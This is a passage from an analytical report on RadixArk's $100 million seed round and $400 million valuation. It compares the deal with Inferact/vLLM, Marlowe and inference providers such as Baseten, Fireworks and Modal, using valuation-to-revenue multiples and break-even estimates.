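The closest comparison for RadixArk is Inferact, which creators and maintainers of the rival engine vLLM founded to build a business on it. Inferact announced a $150 million seed round on 22 January 2026, led jointly by Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed. *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026), by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, puts the valuation at $800 million. TechCrunch reported RadixArk's $400 million valuation in the same month. Investors therefore valued Inferact at twice as much as RadixArk, although both companies have free software for the same job.

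### Inferact and vLLM

The Sky Computing Lab at UC Berkeley developed the first version of vLLM in 2023. Ion Stoica, the lab's director, co-founded Inferact, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). He also co-wrote the SGLang paper, so the two projects have had close ties from the start.

vLLM became known for PagedAttention, a way of storing the KV cache that wastes little memory. Engines used to reserve one unbroken stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest answer it might produce. Suppose they reserved room for 2,048 tokens and a typical request used only 500. Ten requests would fill 20,480 tokens' worth of memory and leave three quarters of it empty. PagedAttention instead hands out memory in small pages as the text grows, and keeps a list of where each request's pages are, since they need not be next to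 each other. With pages of 16 tokens, a 500-token request takes 32 pages, or 512 tokens, and 40 such requests fit where 10 did before.

SGLang's first advance reduced a different kind of waste, computing the same text twice. Each project has since adopted the other's idea. The SGLang paper describes a cache stored in pages of a single token, and vLLM now reuses shared prefixes. Speed tests show small or mixed differences between the engines, so their quality doesn't explain a twofold difference in price.

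vLLM's reach may explain some of it. SiliconANGLE counts more than 2,000 developers who have contributed code, and Analytics India Magazine puts its support at over 500 model designs and 200 types of chip. Stoica's record as a co-founder of Databricks probably helped too, as did competition among investors, since Sequoia Capital, Altimeter and seven others joined the two leads. But Inferact also has to earn money from free software, and its plans are similar to RadixArk's. A blog post by co-founder Woosuk Kwon hints at a paid version in which customers would not manage any servers, and a job advertisement mentions monitoring and disaster recovery. SiliconANGLE's account of these plans includes no training software, so Miles should have narrowed the gap in RadixArk's favour.

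Neither Cooley nor SiliconANGLE says whether Inferact's $800 million valuation includes the new money. If it does, investors valued Inferact at $650 million before the round and bought about 19% of it. If it doesn't, they valued it at $800 million before the round and bought about 16%. RadixArk was valued at $300 million before its round, so Inferact's valuation was 2.2 to 2.7 times as high. Inferact also raised more money for a smaller share of the company, which suggests its founders had more bargaining power.

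### The seed rounds side by side

A seed round more often raises a few million dollars, enough to pay a small team for a year or two. OpenRelay, a five-month-old company that routes requests to different kinds of chips, raised more than that, but its $10 million was still only a tenth of RadixArk's round (Nexithon Technologies, *OpenRelay's $10M seed*, 2026). DeepInfra raised $107 million, about as much as RadixArk, but in a Series B, a much later stage, after running models for customers for nearly four years. It announced the round one day before RadixArk's launch (DeepInfra, 2026).

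The table compares RadixArk's seed round with two other very large ones. Where the share sold has two figures, the first applies if the valuation includes the new money and the second applies if it doesn't.

| Company | Announced | Raised | Valuation | Share sold | What the money backs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadixArk | 5 May 2026 | $100 million | $400 million, including the new money | About 25% | Maintainers of SGLang and Miles, a closed trainer, a hosted platform |
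| Inferact | 22 January 2026 | $150 million | $800 million | 19% or 16% | Maintainers of vLLM, a planned hosted service |
| Marlowe | 23 November 2026 | $277 million | $1.15 billion | 24% or 19% | Data centres with chips from AMD and Etched |

Marlowe is a poor comparison for RadixArk, although Accel led both rounds. Dan Lewis and Kutta Srinivasan, both formerly of Microsoft, founded Marlowe in May 2026 to build data centres for inference without NVIDIA's chips. According to *Accel Leads a $277 Million Seed Round for Marlowe* (2026), the company will spend much of the money on chips, networking equipment and running the sites. Faisal (2026), in *Marlowe Raises $277 Million to Build AI Factories*, adds that the $277 million includes a smaller, earlier round. If investors in that earlier round paid less per share, outside investors own more of Marlowe than the table suggests.

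Buying equipment makes a seed round larger, which has little to do with how promising the company is. Suppose Marlowe spends $200 million on machines that last five years. They would lose $40 million of value a year, and Marlowe would have to earn that much, plus the cost of power and staff, before it made a profit. But it could sell the machines or borrow against them. If RadixArk spends $20 million a year on 50 engineers, it gets nothing that a lender would accept as security, but it can supply the resulting software to another customer at almost no cost, provided the customer brings the chips. Marlowe can grow only by building more capacity, which it plans to finance site by site.

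Even so, if the $1.15 billion includes the new money, investors valued Marlowe at $873 million without it. That is almost three times RadixArk's $300 million, for a six-month-old company whose first site was not due to open until December. Marlowe expects its designs to produce two to three times as much per watt and per dollar as ordinary GPU clouds, but its investors had to judge that claim before any site was running. By November's standards, at least, $300 million was not an extravagant price for an experienced team whose software was already widely used.

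### Companies that already sell inference

Several larger companies run open models for paying customers, which is part of what RadixArk wants to do. They usually report annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Dividing a company's valuation by this figure gives a multiple, and the same multiple shows how much revenue RadixArk would need to support its own price:

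revenue needed = $400 million ÷ (rival's valuation ÷ rival's annualised revenue)

| Company and date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple | Revenue RadixArk would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten, June 2026 | $13 billion | About $600 million in March (estimate) | 21.7 | $18 million |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | $17.5 billion | Just over $1 billion | 17.5 | $23 million |
| Modal, October 2026 | $15.75 billion | Just over $1 billion | 15.8 | $25 million |
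| Baseten, December 2026 | $26 billion to $30 billion | About $1.8 billion (rough calculation) | 14.4 to 16.7 | $24 million to $28 million |
| Together AI, July 2026 | $8.3 billion | $1.15 billion in bookings, not revenue | 7.2 | $55 million |

The figures for Fireworks and Modal are the best in the table because each company announced its revenue along with its price. They come from SVDaily's *Fireworks Explodes With $1.5 Billion Round* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (2026).

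Together's multiple is probably misleadingly low, because CNA's *Together AI raises $800 million at $8.3 billion valuation* gives annual bookings, not revenue. Bookings include signed contracts that customers may not pay for until later. If Together's revenue was half its bookings, the multiple would be 14.4, close to the others.

Baseten doesn't publish its revenue in dollars, so the $600 million is an estimate by the research firm Sacra. Revenue had probably grown by the time of the June round, which would make the true multiple lower. PYMNTS's *AI Inference Startup Baseten Raises $3 Billion* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Baseten's annualised revenue tripled between June and December. Tripling $600 million gives $1.8 billion, but the December figure would be higher if revenue had already passed $600 million in June.

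Baseten's December valuation has two figures because investors bought shares at two prices. If they invested half the money at each price, the average valuation was about $28 billion, slightly below the $30 billion in most headlines. Dina (2026), in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*, cites a Bloomberg report that venture firms have been using such rounds to push up the valuations of AI startups.

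Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that Fireworks was seeking an even higher valuation in October, of $30 billion to $40 billion. At 40 times revenue, a multiple based on that request and Fireworks' July revenue, RadixArk would need only $10 million in revenue to match its $400 million valuation. But Fireworks' revenue had probably grown since July, and investors had not yet agreed to the valuation it sought.

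At the multiples investors have paid, a $400 million valuation corresponds to roughly $25 million of annual revenue. To earn that, RadixArk would need about 155 customers with the $160,000 support contracts in the earlier example.

RadixArk might need less than $25 million in revenue if it sells mostly software. Its rivals spend much of their income on chips. *AI Inference Provider Baseten in Talks to Raise $1 Billion* describes Baseten's business as renting out NVIDIA servers and helping customers train and run models on them. If a rival keeps 31% of its revenue after paying for chips, as in the earlier hosting example, and investors value it at 17.5 times revenue, they are paying about 56 times what is left. At that multiple, if RadixArk kept 80% of its revenue, it would need only about $9 million in revenue to justify its $400 million valuation. If it mainly resells rented chips, the $25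 million figure is the better guide.

### The case that the price was low

RadixArk's supporters can point out that SGLang already processes trillions of tokens a day. Fireworks processed about 40 trillion a day in July, which works out to roughly 7 cents per million tokens on revenue of $1 billion a year. At that rate, RadixArk could earn $25 million a year from 1 trillion tokens a day, and it would need less than that to match Fireworks' ratio of valuation to revenue.

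But this argument is weaker than it looks, because if SGLang processes 3 trillion tokens a day, RadixArk would have to host about a third of the engine's traffic. Google, Microsoft and xAI have their own chips and will not pay RadixArk to host their models.

Growing demand is a better argument. In June, Baseten's *Announcing our Series F* reported that its inference volume had grown 40-fold in a year and its revenue 20-fold. Fireworks' daily tokens grew from 15 trillion to more than 40 trillion between funding rounds, while its revenue grew fivefold. Modal's business grew more than 15-fold in a year. Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing Gimlet's Series B*, put overall growth in monthly token generation at sixfold in 12 months. These figures all come from companies that sell inference and were raising money, but several already have revenue near or above $1 billion, so the demand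 is real.

The effect on prices is less clear. Baseten's revenue grew half as fast as its volume, so it earned about half as much per unit of work, while Fireworks' revenue per token nearly doubled. The two companies sell different mixes of shared and reserved capacity, and customers pay more per token when they move to larger models. RadixArk can't assume that its revenue will grow as fast as its volume.

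Fireworks also reports that 95% of the tokens it serves come from models that customers have specialised. This is some of the missing evidence that companies want their own models, and it supports Accel's argument for investing in training software such as Miles. However, a few heavy users could account for much of that traffic. Cursor, a Fireworks customer, makes a coding assistant, so like Decagon it is not a typical business.

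The strongest argument is that a seed investor needs only a small chance of a very large success. Suppose RadixArk either becomes as valuable as Fireworks was in July or fails completely, and that later funding rounds reduce today's shareholders to 60% of the company:

break-even chance of success = $400 million ÷ (60% × $17.5 billion) = 3.8%

Investors want to do better than break even on average, since they must wait years and might be wrong about the odds. If they want three times their money on average, the chance has to be about 11%. That seems plausible for a team that wrote a leading engine and has close contacts with model developers and chip suppliers.

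However, the price looks low mainly because rivals' valuations rose after investors agreed to it. They had done so by January, when they couldn't know what Fireworks would be worth in July. Palazzolo and Roof put Baseten at $5 billion in the round before its June one. If success meant reaching $5 billion, RadixArk's investors needed a 13% chance of success to break even and a 40% chance to triple their money on average, which is a lot to expect of a company that had not yet announced a product.

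RadixArk's value may not rise as fast as these companies' valuations did. Baseten's valuation grew by a factor of 2 to 2.3 between June and December while its revenue tripled, so investors ended up paying less for each dollar of revenue. Modal's valuation and usage both more than tripled in the five months to October. Investors were mostly paying for growth that had already happened. RadixArk has reported wider use of its free software, but no comparable growth in revenue.

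### The case that the price was high

RadixArk has disclosed no revenue. OpenRelay says it reached $10 million in annualised revenue within five months of its founding, and it raised a tenth as much as RadixArk. RadixArk was about nine months old when it launched, and had better-known software and customers. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenRelay earns money on every request and may pass most of it on to the owners of the chips. Nexithon Technologies suggests looking next at OpenRelay's margin. Still, OpenRelay shows that a small company in this market can find paying customers quickly.

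Customers also have many substitutes. vLLM is free, and Inferact has more money than RadixArk to improve it. NVIDIA gives away TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo, and has invested in DeepInfra, which supports Dynamo. Some of this software works alongside SGLang rather than replacing it, but each free component leaves RadixArk with less to charge for. In an article about Baseten's December round, Inc. Russia warns that NVIDIA and other big suppliers of computing are entering the market, which could force independent companies to cut prices while still paying heavily for chips.

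The larger inference companies are moving into the rest of RadixArk's intended business too. In November, Baseten launched Loops, which companies can use to train models further on their own data, and a sandbox service for AI agents. Modal plans more training products and already earns $300 million a year from sandboxes alone. It has started close to 3 billion sandboxes since 2023, about 3,000 times the 944,000 that RadixArk's service ran for the DaisyRose project. Modal's sales show that companies will pay for the kind of sandbox service RadixArk has built, but RadixArk would have to win customers from more experienced suppliers.

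Some of RadixArk's backers have also invested in its rivals. Accel led Modal's $750 million round in October, Spark Capital was one of three firms that led Baseten's round in June, and NVIDIA has invested in Baseten, Fireworks and Together. These investors' knowledge of the market makes their judgement of the price more credible. But they will profit from growth in inference even if RadixArk fails, so their participation is weaker evidence that they expect RadixArk in particular to win.

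There were also signs in October that demand might slow. Newcomer's *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* reported that spending on AI tokens was levelling out, according to data from Ramp, which provides company payment cards. CoreWeave's bonds were yielding 15%, while its business plan needed borrowing costs of around 6%. Token use can still grow when spending is level if each token gets cheaper, and Baseten's growth up to December suggests that companies were at least moving their spending towards open models. Trouble for data centre owners could even help RadixArk by letting it rent chips for less. But a real fall in demand would hurt everyone in the business, including a company that only sells software.

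RadixArk's price can also be judged by how large the company would have to become to give its investors a good return. Suppose they want to turn their $100 million into $1 billion, and later rounds reduce their 25% stake to 15%. RadixArk would then have to be worth about $6.7 billion. Its growth would probably have slowed by then, so a revenue multiple of 10 is more realistic than 17, and it would need about $670 million in annual revenue. Fireworks and Modal have both passed $1 billion, so the target is possible, but RadixArk would have to grow to more than half of either company's present size. Annual revenue of $25 million would make the price look reasonable today, but its investors are hoping for something closer to $670 million.
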